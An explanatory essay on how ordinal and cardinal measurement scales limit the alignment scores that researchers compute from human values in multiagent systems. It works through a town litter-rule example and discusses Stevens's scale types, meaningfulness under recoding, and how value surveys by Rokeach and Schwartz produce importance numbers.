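# Ordinal and cardinal scales of value importance, and the alignment measures they permit

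## How an alignment score is built from values

An alignment score is a number that expresses how well a rule, a decision or a way of behaving fits a set of human values. Researchers compute such scores for multiagent systems, which are groups of software agents (programs that choose their own actions) that interact with one another and often with people. Examples include delivery robots on a shared pavement and trading programs in a market. The researchers want to choose rules for these groups, or train the agents, so that the results respect what people care about. They borrow heavily from social psychology, where Shalom Schwartz described ten basic values that people in many cultures recognise but rank differently. To compute a score from such a list, someone has to turn what people care about into numbers and do arithmetic with them. Whether the arithmetic makes sense depends on how much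 information the numbers carry.

### Importance and satisfaction

A value is an abstract concept, such as fairness or safety, that guides behaviour and helps people judge outcomes. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) reached roughly this view in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* after comparing ten definitions from the literature. The theorists disagreed about what kind of thing a value is (a belief, a principle, a conviction), but they largely agreed that values concern which actions or outcomes a person or group finds desirable.

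Value importance is how much a value matters to an agent relative to its other values. Value satisfaction is how far a given state, action or outcome fulfils one value. A resident may care about clean streets more than anything else and live on a filthy one, so cleanliness has high importance for her but low satisfaction. The reverse is true of someone who hardly notices litter and lives on a spotless street. The two are easy to confuse because a phrase like "cleanliness scores high here" can describe either how much residents care about cleanliness or how clean the street is.

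An agent's value system is its set of values together with their relative importance. Importance can be expressed as a ranking of the values or as weights, which multiply the satisfaction of each value in a sum over values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "value system" to mean the agent's ranking of outcomes, based on both the importance of its values and how well each outcome satisfies them.

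The satisfaction of a value like "fairness" cannot be measured from the word alone, so a grounding function assigns each outcome a satisfaction number for each value in a given domain. In an example about drivers choosing a route, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ground efficiency in travel time and sustainability in fuel consumption, both with a minus sign because less is better. The choice of grounding can be contentious. Osman and d'Inverno describe uHelp, an app for asking one's social network for everyday favours. A community of single parents understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking without ever offering. That definition was useless to a community supporting older people, who mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer, so fairness there came to mean an even division of work among the volunteers. The same week of favours could therefore satisfy fairness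 in one community and violate it in the other.

### Norms and the worlds they change

A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action in a system of agents, and a normative multiagent system is one whose members act under such rules. Designers can enforce norms either by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or by sanctions, which discourage them (*Reasoning about Norms Revision*, 2018). For example, a software platform can refuse a forbidden request, but a town that wants less litter mostly has to rely on sanctions.

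To work out what a norm does, researchers usually model the world as a transition system, a set of states linked by actions. A path is a chain of links, each beginning where the previous one ended, and represents one possible future. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) treats a norm as a change to this model. For example, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the worker has all of it if there are no taxes, but only 80% of it under a 20% income tax. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) follows the same scheme, computing alignment within the new transition system that a norm creates. Researchers therefore judge a norm by the futures it makes possible. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't represent norms explicitly but include their effects in the probabilities of the links, so that a forbidden action leads to one state if someone detects and punishes it and to another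 if nobody does.

### Five steps, with a rule on litter

Suppose a town council has to choose between two rules. A sweeping duty would require every household to clear the pavement outside its door each morning. A fine would punish anyone caught dropping litter, and nobody would have to sweep. Two values are at stake, cleanliness and free time, and the council consults two residents, Ana and Ben. For each rule, it considers one future in which most people comply and another in which most ignore it. The illustrative satisfaction numbers run from −1 to 1, with 0 for the town as it is today.

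| Rule | If most people comply | If most people ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping duty | cleanliness 0.9, free time −0.5 | cleanliness 0.1, free time −0.1 |
| Fine | cleanliness 0.6, free time 0 | cleanliness −0.2, free time 0 |

A typical score takes five steps.

1. Record importance. Ana gives cleanliness a weight of 0.7 and free time 0.3; Ben gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If all Ana ever said was that cleanliness comes first, then 0.6 or 0.9 would fit her answer as well as 0.7 does.
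2. Record satisfaction, which is what the table does. Another reasonable grounding of "cleanliness" would put different numbers in the same cells.
3. Combine across values, by multiplying each satisfaction number by its weight and adding up. For Ana, a sweeping duty that people obey comes to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.48. The sum makes sense only if she chose her weights with these particular units in mind.
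4. Average over possible futures. With both futures counted equally, Ana's score is 0.26 for the sweeping duty and 0.14 for the fine, and Ben's scores are 0.02 and 0.08. An average presupposes that equal steps along the scale stand for equal amounts of satisfaction (in measurement theory, at least an interval scale).
5. Combine across agents. The mean of the two residents' scores is 0.14 for the sweeping duty and 0.11 for the fine, so the council makes everybody sweep. Taking that mean presupposes that a point on Ben's scale is worth the same as a point on Ana's.

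The margin is thin, and changes that look harmless reverse the result. Doubling every free-time figure in the table keeps all the numbers between −1 and 1 and leaves the outcomes in the same order on free time, but the sweeping duty then scores 0.005 and the fine 0.11. With the original table, multiplying both of Ben's scores by three leaves his own preference unchanged, but the fine then wins by 0.19 to 0.16. Thirty times as much data would not help, because the problem is what the numbers mean.

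A simulation by Sierra and colleagues shows how much can hang on the grounding alone. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other although both do better if both cooperate, and compared three tax rules on the winnings. They scored the value of equality in four ways. When one player always cooperated and the other chose at random, a tax that rose with winnings came out best under the score that measured how equal the players' totals were. Under a score that looked only at the player's own gain, having no tax came out best. (It is a stretch to call this last score a reading of equality at all, but the authors include it as one that an agent might adopt.)

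The same authors average the change in satisfaction over every link of every possible future path. When there are too many paths, they sample some at random, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where they use 20,000 paths of ten games each. This method treats all links as equally probable. They acknowledge that real links are not equally probable and say they make the assumption for simplicity.

The last step depends on people agreeing about what the values mean. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a society has a near-consensus on what each value means, gives medicine as a real-world example, and treats a shared grounding as necessary for comparing people's value systems. That seems right, but a shared grounding solves only part of the problem. In the litter example,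 Ana and Ben share a grounding because they use one table, yet tripling Ben's scores still changed the winner.

Researchers can calculate a group's alignment score over several values by combining each person's values first and then the people, or by combining the people on each value first and then the values. Sierra and colleagues point out that plain averages give the same answer either way, but that the order can matter if each agent may combine values in its own way.

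### What the main frameworks record

Researchers have represented value systems as taxonomies, weights, orderings of values, and preferences between alternatives. The representation they choose determines which of the five steps they can take.

Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) uses only an ordering of values. It models a debate as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and assigns each argument the one value it promotes or defends. An audience is an ordering of the values, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. In the paper's example, some people would raise taxes to promote equality and others would lower them to promote enterprise. Both camps accept each other's predictions and think both goods worth having, so only a preference between the values can settle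 the dispute. The model does not record how much equality a tax rise would bring. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, apply it to a debate on banning diesel cars. Two experts start from the same seven arguments but rank the values differently, so the set of successful attacks differs between them. The method evaluates arguments without producing a score that could be averaged.

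Serramia and colleagues' method for choosing norms also starts from a ranking of values. They then assign a degree to which each norm promotes or demotes each value. To multiply these degrees by the ranking, they have to turn it into numbers.

Osman and d'Inverno arrange values in a taxonomy, with abstract concepts such as fairness at the top, narrower concepts below them, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom, such as whether members' requests for help are in proportion to their offers. Any node can have an importance from −1 to 1, which is negative if the agent opposes the value. They call this range "an arbitrary choice" and also allow other ranges or just an ordering. To calculate alignment, they multiply each property's importance by its degree of satisfaction and average the results. For example, two properties with importance 1 and 0.5 and satisfaction 0.5 and 0.9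 give a score of (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475.

In the value-learning work of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, an algorithm infers the numbers from people's choices and comparisons. Each value's importance is a weight, and the weights add up to one. For a driver who counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, weights of 2 and 1 become 2/3 and 1/3. This rescaling leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged because it multiplies all the weights by the same positive number.

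| Framework | Importance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bench-Capon | An order of values for each audience | No quantity; each argument has one value |
| Serramia and colleagues | A ranking of values, ties allowed | A degree from −1 to 1 to which a norm promotes a value |
| Sierra and colleagues | An order in the informal account; no weights in the formulas, and the sample average counts all values equally | A number from −1 to 1 for how much an agent prefers one state to another with respect to a value |
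| Osman and d’Inverno | A number on the nodes of a taxonomy, from −1 to 1 in their examples | The degree to which behaviour satisfies each checkable property |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Weights that add up to one | For each value, a sum of rewards along a course of action, with no fixed range |

The entries in the right-hand column differ more than they appear to. Sierra and colleagues record a comparison between two states, while Osman and d'Inverno record a level. In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define alignment with a single value only as an order on courses of action. They then choose a numerical function that reproduces that order and add its results across values. Many functions reproduce the same order, so the total can depend on which one they choose.

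Sierra and colleagues briefly discuss in a footnote what this adding requires. They judge values by their consequences, following consequentialism, the family of ethical views that assess actions by their outcomes. Consequentialism, they write, "eventually commits to commensurable values", meaning values that one can measure against each other. They add that it does not require a particular way of combining them, and that a single system may allow several ways of combining and scoring.

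The footnote gives no argument, and the strength of its claim depends on what "commensurable" means. In a weak sense, it means that outcomes can be ranked even when values conflict. The claim is then hard to deny, because anyone who wants an overall verdict on outcomes must be able to rank them. In a stronger sense, it means that there is a rate of exchange between values, which judging by outcomes does not require. Ana could compare the two rules on cleanliness alone and use free time only to break a tie. She would still be judging by outcomes, but without a rate of exchange. A weighted sum introduces one, since weights of 0.7 for cleanliness and 0.3 for free time commit her to giving up as much as seven points of free time for three points of cleanliness, even if no one ever asked her about that trade.

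## Scale types and the statements each one permits

We need an account of how people assign numbers to things before we can tell which features of numbers like Ana's weights describe a person and which come only from the arithmetic. The standard account is the representational theory of measurement, which psychologists, economists and mathematicians developed mostly in the second half of the twentieth century. On this theory, to measure something is to assign numbers that preserve a pattern of comparisons. Any feature of the numbers that does not come from the comparisons depends on a choice the measurer could have made differently.

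### From comparisons to numbers

Suppose an interviewer asks Carla, who runs a fleet of delivery robots, which value matters more in each pair among safety, fairness and speed. She puts safety above fairness, fairness above speed, and safety above speed. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call such a set of objects and observed relations an empirical structure and warn that it is a drastic reduction of what happened. Carla may have hesitated over one pair and answered another at once, but if the interviewer records only her answers, no later calculation can recover that difference.

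The next step is a mapping to numbers. Write a ≽ b for "a matters at least as much as b". A mapping f represents Carla's answers if

f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≽ b.

One method is to count, for each value, how many values on the list it matters at least as much as, including itself. Safety then gets 3, fairness 2 and speed 1. The method works for any finite list if the comparisons are connected and transitive. Connected means that Carla has a verdict on every pair, where a tie counts as a verdict. Transitive means that if a matters at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, then a matters at least as much as c. If Carla had put speed above safety, her answers would have been circular, and no numbers could represent them, because safety would need a number larger than itself. Evidence can therefore refute even the claim that a person's values form a ranking.

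The numbers 10, 2 and 1 fit Carla's answers, and so do 1000, 0.5 and −7. Any function that keeps larger numbers larger turns one mapping that fits her answers into another. A transformation of the numbers is permissible if it preserves everything the scale records, and the set of permissible transformations defines the scale type. Luce and Suppes use "existence problem" for finding a mapping and "uniqueness problem" for determining how far it can vary.

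Fewer mappings are possible when the numbers must represent more than order. A pan balance orders objects by weight, but people can also put two objects in the same pan. A mapping for weight must represent this combining too, so that f(a and b together) = f(a) + f(b). Luce and Suppes consider a set of identical pieces, any two of which balance, and show that every mapping must give a pile of n pieces n times the number it gives a single piece. If one mapping gives a single piece 5 and another gives it 1, the first gives every pile five times the number that the second does. Two mappings for weight can therefore differ only by a constant multiplier, as grams and ounces do.

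### Stevens's scale types

Nobody can combine fairness and safety the way one combines two weights in the pan of a balance. Norman Campbell, a physicist and philosopher of physics, held that measurement from first principles requires some such way of combining things, and he concluded that psychologists had never measured anything and probably never would. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee on the question in 1932, and its members still disagreed when they reported in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, blamed the deadlock on the word "measurement" itself. He was a Harvard psychologist and had a stake in the dispute, since the committee had used his loudness scale as its test case.

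Stevens proposed counting any assignment of numerals to objects by a rule as measurement, and classifying measurements by what the measurer can determine about the objects. The measurer may be able to determine only whether two objects are equal, or also which is greater, or also whether two differences are equal, or also whether two ratios are equal. The more the measurer can determine, the fewer transformations of the numerals are permissible.

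| Scale type | Permissible transformation | Measures permitted (each row adds to those above) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Number of cases, most common category | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | x → f(x), with f strictly increasing | Median, percentiles, rank correlation | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Differences, comparisons of means, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates |
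| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Ratios, percentages, geometric means | Length, weight |

Stevens's criterion for a permitted measure was invariance. For example, if three minerals have hardness 1, 3 and 5, the middle one is at both the median and the mean. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order, such as squaring the numbers to get 1, 9 and 25. The middle mineral is still at the median, but the mean is now 11.7, which matches none of the minerals. An interval scale allows only changes of the form ax + b, which keep the middle mineral at the mean.

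An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, permits comparisons of differences between values but not of ratios between them. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30, and this remains true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. The ratios change because each scale has its own conventional zero: the rise from 10 to 20 doubles the number in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68.

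Sources differ on where rank correlation belongs in the table. Rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, and no order-preserving change to the original numbers can alter it, because the ranks stay the same. Stevens nevertheless listed it under interval scales in 1946, because the usual formula treats the steps between successive ranks as equal. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, list ordinal correlations among the statistics permitted for ordinal data when they summarise his scheme. Both placements are reasonable. The coefficient is safe as a number computed from ranks, but Stevens's objection applies if someone reads it as a measure of how far apart two people's priorities are.

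Stevens named the scale types but, as Narens and Luce (1986) complain in *Measurement*, gave no argument for why these types and not others should arise. They also complain that he relied on intuition when he claimed that his own methods produced ratio scales. The formal treatment came from David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, whose three-volume *Foundations of Measurement* began to appear in 1971. They start from conditions on the comparisons, such as transitivity, that an experimenter can often check. From these they prove a representation theorem, showing that a suitable mapping exists, and a uniqueness theorem, showing how far it can vary. The scale type is then a result that depends on the conditions holding.

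Storing a value's importance as a decimal between −1 and 1 is a choice of data format. It is no evidence that the importance lies on an interval scale, so anyone who claims that it does needs other evidence. Stevens offered a quick check. If the numbers would serve their purpose just as well after someone squared or cubed them, they do not form even an interval scale.

### Testing a claim by recoding

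A statement is meaningful, in the technical sense used here, if no permissible transformation of the scale changes whether it is true. A false statement can therefore be meaningful. For example, "Speed matters more than safety" is meaningful because it is false of Carla under every permissible coding of her answers.

Take the coding safety 3, fairness 2, speed 1, and recode it as 10, 2, 1. Three claims about Carla fare differently.

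"Fairness matters more than speed" is true in both codings, and in every other coding that preserves her order, because it only repeats one of her answers.

"Fairness is twice as important as speed" is also true under both codings, because the recoding happens to leave the 2 and the 1 unchanged. But 10, 9, 1 is equally faithful to what she told the interviewer, and under that coding fairness scores nine times as much as speed. The claim fails because it would have to hold under every permissible recoding.

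"The average importance of safety and speed exceeds the importance of fairness" is false in the first coding, where both equal 2. It is true in the second coding, where the average is 5.5, although Carla's views are the same in both.

The verdicts depend on the scale type, so the same claims do better if there is evidence for a stronger scale.

| Claim about Carla | If importance is ordinal | If importance is interval | If importance is ratio |
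|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness matters more than speed | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Fairness is twice as important as speed | Not meaningful: 10, 9, 1 makes it nine times | Not meaningful: adding 5 throughout gives 7 against 6 | Meaningful |
| Safety and speed average more than fairness | Not meaningful: 10, 2, 1 reverses it | Meaningful | Meaningful |

The test applies to statements, so a statement that uses an average can still pass on an ordinal scale. "Safety and fairness average more than speed" is true under every order-preserving coding, because each ranks above speed. Using the median can be a mistake when the number of cases is even, because people usually report the midpoint between the two middle cases, and Stevens pointed out that an ordinal scale does not permit this interpolation.

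Doubling the free-time figures in the litter example, which made the fine overtake the sweeping duty, applied this same test to a whole alignment score. If the unit for free time is arbitrary, the doubled figures contain the same information as the originals, so "the sweeping duty is better aligned" is not a meaningful statement. Tying the weights to the units, so that doubling the figures halves the weight, would make it meaningful, but this requires evidence about how Ana and Ben trade one value against the other.

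Narens and Luce write that a full understanding of meaningfulness remains a challenge and that it is not clear when invariance is an adequate criterion for it. This doubt hardly matters for a claim that reverses when one recodes the same answers, because nobody should choose a rule for a town based on such a claim, whatever else meaningfulness requires.

### From an order to an interval scale

Carla's ranking cannot support the claim about averages, but further evidence from Carla might.

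One source is comparisons of differences, such as whether the gap in importance between safety and fairness is larger than the gap between fairness and speed. A mapping φ now has to satisfy φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d) exactly when the respondent judges the gap from a to b to be at least as large as the gap from c to d. Such a mapping exists only if her answers are consistent. One condition the interviewer can check is that if the gap from x to y is at least as large as the gap from x′ to y′, and the gap from y to z is at least as large as the gap from y′ to z′, then the gap from x to z is at least as large as the gap from x′ to z′.

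A few such answers only narrow the range of possible numbers. If Carla says that the gap between safety and fairness is the larger one, both 10, 2, 1 and 4, 2, 1 fit, and no change of the form ax + b turns one into the other. To determine the numbers up to such a change, one needs a series of equally spaced items, like the centimetre marks on a ruler, which measurement theorists call a standard sequence. Half a dozen abstract values provide very few such items. Outcomes can vary in small steps (a delivery can take 20, 21 or 22 minutes), so an interval scale is probably easier to establish for value satisfaction than for value importance.

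Choices between lotteries give another way to measure the spacing between options. Suppose Carla is indifferent between a delivery that takes 20 minutes for certain and a coin toss between 10 minutes and 60. If she judges gambles by their average satisfaction, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, then 20 minutes lies halfway between 10 and 60 on her satisfaction scale.

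Trade-offs between attributes can also establish equal steps in satisfaction, without involving chance. Suppose she is indifferent between 30-minute deliveries with two near misses a month and 20-minute deliveries with three. She is also indifferent between 20-minute deliveries with two near misses and 14-minute deliveries with three. Cutting the time from 30 minutes to 20 and cutting it from 20 to 14 each compensate for the same extra near miss. The two cuts are therefore equal steps in satisfaction, provided that time and safety contribute separately to her judgement. The theory of additive conjoint measurement provides axioms for testing that condition.

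All of these facts about Carla could have turned out otherwise. This is different from simply declaring that the steps are equal. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner built scales of sensation by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that people can reliably detect, and treating each as one equal step. Luce and Suppes refuse to call this representational measurement, because Fechner gave no empirical reason to think the steps were equal. Likewise, when a questionnaire asks people to rate the importance of fairness from one to five, there is no empirical reason to think the steps are equal until somebody checks.

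### How few well-behaved scales there are

Narens and Luce report that, for a large and natural class of cases, no scale allows more freedom than an interval scale but less than an ordinal one. In those cases, a researcher who cannot get evidence for an interval scale has no intermediate scale to fall back on.

Reference points illustrate the result. A length scale needs only one, since calling a particular bar one metre fixes every other length. Celsius needs two, the freezing and boiling points of water. No finite number of reference points fixes an ordinal scale, because even after assigning numbers to a hundred minerals, one can still stretch or squeeze the numbers of those in between.

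Narens and Luce make this exact with symmetries, rearrangements of the objects that preserve every relation among them. A structure is M-point homogeneous if some symmetry carries any M objects onto any other M objects in the same order. It is N-point unique if any two symmetries that agree on N objects agree on all of them. Homogeneity measures how alike the objects are in the theory, and uniqueness measures how many reference points are needed to determine a symmetry. For both properties, ratio scales have degree 1, interval scales have degree 2, and ordinal scales have infinite degree.

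Narens proved that, for measurement onto the whole line of real numbers, no scale has finite degrees of homogeneity and uniqueness that are both above 2, so there is no scale with three reference points. Theodore Alper showed that the only mixed case has homogeneity 1 and uniqueness 2. Its permissible transformations are x → kⁿx + s, where k is fixed and n is any integer, so the zero is free but the unit can change only by powers of k. The scales with homogeneity of at least 1 and finite uniqueness are therefore the ratio scale, the interval scale and this one, which lies between them. Ordinal scales are excluded because their uniqueness is not finite.

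The theorem assumes homogeneity, meaning that no object stands out from the rest. Probability breaks this assumption because an event that is certain to happen is unlike any other event. Value satisfaction may also break it, if it runs from complete violation to complete fulfilment and those end points are real features of the situation. Narens and Luce list structures without homogeneity among the unsolved problems, and they remark that many psychological attributes appear to be bounded. The theorem also concerns idealised continuous domains, and a list of ten values is not continuous. A ranking of ten values with a few judgements about gaps holds more information than an order and less than an interval scale. It has no simple family of transformations, so anyone who uses it has to test each claim against every set of numbers that fits the answers.

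### Does "better than" have one scale type?

Rast (2024) argues in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?* (*Journal of Value Inquiry*) that saying one plan is "much better" or "ten times better" than another does not settle whether evaluation is cardinal by nature. He disagrees with philosophers and linguists who infer interval scales from words such as "much" and "slightly", or ratio scales from phrases such as "two times better".

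Rast answers that ranks alone can give all these expressions a meaning. If four phones are ranked a, b, c, d and scored from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, a scores twice as much as c, and "a is twice as good as c" can mean just that. "Much better" can mean a large enough gap in rank, as a share of the list's length. With seven items and a threshold of 0.3, the best item is much better than the fifth, since 7/7 − 3/7 is about 0.57. The third is better than the fifth, but not much better, since 5/7 − 3/7 is about 0.29.

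This is enough to show that we can't infer the scale type from how people talk, but the rank-based reading has an odd consequence. If we add a fifth phone that is worse than the others, a scores 5 and c scores 3, so a is no longer twice as good as c, although neither phone has changed. Most people who say "twice as good" would not accept that, and I suspect they are either exaggerating or claiming something their evidence does not support.

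Another argument for cardinal scales is that they are useful, since without them nobody could multiply satisfaction by a probability. Rast calls this a fallacious appeal to consequences, and he is right, because the usefulness of a calculation doesn't show that the data support it. He thinks the scale type depends on what people are comparing. Someone choosing bathroom tiles considers their price, how easy they are to replace, and their looks. Price lies on a ratio scale, but for looks there is often only a ranking with ties. Comparisons based on a rule are similar. Paying a debt is better than not paying it, but "three times better" has no literal meaning. Rast concedes that, on this view, it is hard to combine an ordinal dimension with a ratio one without losing information.

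Rast also grants that elicitation methods can force people's judgements onto a ratio scale, but he doubts that this shows the intensities existed beforehand. The disagreement is about whether people who answer trade-off questions report an existing rate of exchange or invent one on the spot. Stable and consistent answers would be good evidence of an existing rate, but without them Rast's doubt stands.

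Measuring a value in a physical unit does not settle its scale type either. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the psychologist Norman Anderson's point that recording the same process as a duration or as a velocity can give different statistics. Suppose two drivers each cover 10 kilometres. Under one traffic rule they take 10 and 30 minutes, and under another they take 18 minutes each. The second rule has the better average time, 18 minutes against 20. The first has the better average speed, 40 kilometres an hour against about 33. Minutes and kilometres an hour are both ratio scales, but which of them has steps that match equal steps in the satisfaction of efficiency depends on the drivers.

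### The quarrel over forbidden statistics

Textbooks presented Stevens's table as a list of prohibitions. Velleman and Wilkinson describe charts, often inside the back cover, where students could look up the right test for their type of data, and statistical programs that blocked an analysis until the user changed the declared scale of a variable. Williams (2021) writes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that most researchers and students in psychology learn Stevens's levels and the rules that go with them. Statisticians were hostile, and Gaito (1980), in *Measurement Scales and Statistics*, knew of no mathematical statistician who agreed with Stevens.

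*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) uses a story to challenge Stevens's rules. A retired professor, who used to teach that test scores must not be averaged, sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their numbers are too low. Shirt numbers are the standard example of a nominal scale, so Stevens's rules do not permit taking their mean, but a statistician computes it anyway. The numbers in the machine average 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16, and the freshmen's 1,600 numbers average 50.3. That gap is ten times the typical chance variation in the mean of so large a sample, and would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, whatever the population looks like. When the professor protests, the statistician replies that the numbers "don't remember where they came from".

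The statistician's conclusion is sound, but it is about the printed numerals and how the machine dispensed them. Relabelling the shirts would change what the freshmen complained about, so it is not a permissible transformation for their question. The same mean would not have supported a conclusion that the freshmen were worse players.

Velleman and Wilkinson argue that scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows. They describe a reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door, and the winning number was 126. One guest checked it against her own ticket, treating it as a label. She then looked round and remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, treating it as a count. Another guest, who held number 56, realised that he had arrived too early to win, treating it as a position in an order. Similarly, Carla's 3 for safety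 is three times a 1 when read as a count of the values that safety matters at least as much as, but it is only a rank when read as a measure of how much safety matters to her.

They add that the categories fit real statistics and real data badly. A trimmed mean, which discards some of the highest and lowest cases before averaging, can lie anywhere between the ordinary mean and the median, so it fits no row of the table. The statistician John Tukey, whom they quote, objected that real measurements are seldom perfectly interval. When an instrument is slightly inaccurate, treating its readings only as ranks loses most of the information they contain.

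Measurement theorists reply that the rules limit what people may conclude from a computed number, so anyone may still compute a mean. Luce argued in 1959 that if a permissible change of scale alters the interpretation of a statistic, the substantive conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of representation. Stevens had already written that outlawing means on ordinal data would probably serve no good purpose, because they often lead to fruitful results, but he asked for caution with the conclusions. Velleman and Wilkinson want analysts to explore freely and then check whether the data could plausibly support the scale that their conclusion requires. They disagree with measurement theory much less than their title suggests, because they would keep the check and move it to the end of the analysis.

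For alignment scores, the reply seems to me to win, although Tukey's point about approximation survives it.

 

Stevens says that a mean on an ordinal scale is wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. A researcher who suspects that the steps are nearly equal can therefore vary their sizes within reason and see whether the ranking of the rules holds. It usually will if the margin between the rules is wide, but it might not in the litter example, where the margin is thin.

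Velleman and Wilkinson defend forbidden statistics mainly on the grounds that, in a wide range of cases, they have produced results that held up and proved useful. Lord's professor could test the statistician's claim by going back to the machine, and in a little over a billion samples of 1,600 he found only two with means as extreme as the statistician had named. Alignment scores seldom get such a test. Researchers could run one, for example by asking Carla, after she has lived with two rules, which she would keep, and comparing her answer with the scores. Until they do, there is no record of success to weigh against the fact that another coding of the same answers would have led to the other rule being chosen.

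## Where importance numbers come from: rankings, ratings and observed choices

Carla's interviewer ordered her values by having her compare them two at a time, but few researchers collect importance data that way. Most ask people to rank or rate a list of values, and a growing number record what people choose and fit numbers to the choices afterwards. Each procedure gives every value a number, but the procedures differ in whether the gap between two numbers means anything and, if so, what.

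### Ranking a list

Milton Rokeach, an American social psychologist, devised the best-known ranking task. Osman and d'Inverno quote his definition of a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one end state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. His Value Survey therefore has two lists of 18 values each, one of end states, such as a world at peace, and one of ways of behaving, such as honesty. People rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives.

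For a single person, the resulting numbers from 1 to 18 form an ordinal scale, but unlike scores on an ordinary ordinal scale, they always add up to 171, however much or little the person cares about the whole list. Psychologists call scores ipsative when each person's scores sum to the same constant. If one value moves up in a person's ranking, others have to move down, so across a sample the values correlate negatively on average (about −0.06 for 18 equally variable ranks) even if they are unrelated. A researcher who finds that people who prize equality rank freedom low therefore has to consider how much of that pattern comes from the ranking format.

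Averaging ranks over a population is defensible if we read them as counts, as we can with Carla's 3 for safety. An average rank of 4.2 for freedom means that respondents placed an average of 3.2 other values above it, regardless of the distances between the values.

### Rating each value separately

Shalom Schwartz asked for ratings instead. In the survey he introduced in the early 1990s, people rate each of nearly sixty values as a guiding principle in their lives. A 7 means "of supreme importance", 6 very important, 3 important, 0 not important, and −1 that the person opposes the value. Unlike ranking, rating allows ties, and it lets people report that they care about everything on the list or about very little of it.

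The labels are unevenly spaced. "Important" is three points below "very important", which is one point below "supreme importance". Schwartz left room at the top because people call nearly every value at least somewhat important, so most of the distinctions they draw are among high ratings. This is sensible questionnaire design, but it doesn't show that the steps are equal, so each person's ratings remain ordinal. The step from 0 to −1 is even harder to treat as equal to the others, because it goes from indifference to opposition.

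Schwartz later wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire for people who find abstract ratings difficult. Each portrait describes a person in a sentence or two, for example someone who thinks it important to be creative and do things in an original way. Respondents say how much the person is like them by choosing one of six answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits. Researchers code the answers from 1 to 6 and average the portraits that belong to the same value. They therefore infer a value's importance from how similar respondents say they are to the portraits, and averaging assumes equal steps between the six answers.

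### Subtracting each person's own mean

A well-known weakness of ratings is that people use the same scale differently. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on a survey experiment described below, notes that ratings relate each item to fixed points on a scale, but that the meaning of those points varies from person to person. It also warns that people in some groups may be more likely than people in others to call everything desirable, which would bias any comparison between the groups.

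Schwartz's remedy is centring, which means subtracting each person's mean rating over the whole list from each of that person's scores.

| Respondent | Safety | Fairness | Speed | Own mean | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Finn | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Gita | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3, 0, −3 |

After centring, Eva and Finn have identical scores. The subtraction may have removed only Eva's habit of choosing high numbers, or it may have removed a real difference in how much she and Finn care about all three values. The ratings don't show which. Centred scores therefore can't be used to compare how much two people care about values overall. A score of 0 for fairness also no longer means "not important". It means that fairness is as important to the person as their average value, which for Eva was "very important".

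Schwartz can reply that his theory doesn't need the lost information. In the definition that Osman and d'Inverno quote from him, people order their values by importance relative to one another, and these priorities guide their choices. That is a good reply when the question is which values a person favours over others, but it doesn't help a council decide whether Eva's concerns should count for more than Finn's because she cares more.

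After centring, Gita's scores are still spread three times as widely as Eva's. She may have stronger priorities, or she may just like to use the ends of the scale. Some researchers then divide by each person's standard deviation, which makes the spreads equal by assumption. Centred scores sum to zero for everyone, so they are ipsative, like ranks.

Centred scores also can't be used directly as weights in an alignment score, because some are negative and weights here cannot be. Adding a constant can make them all positive, but the weights then depend on the constant. Adding 2 to Eva's scores gives 3, 2 and 1, so safety gets half of the total weight. Adding 5 gives 6, 5 and 4, so safety gets 40%. Nothing Eva said favours either constant.

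### Best and worst

Another way to avoid the problem of ratings bunching at the high end is to make people choose between values. In a best–worst task, respondents see several small sets of values and pick the most and least important in each. A value's score is usually the number of times they pick it as most important minus the number of times they pick it as least important.

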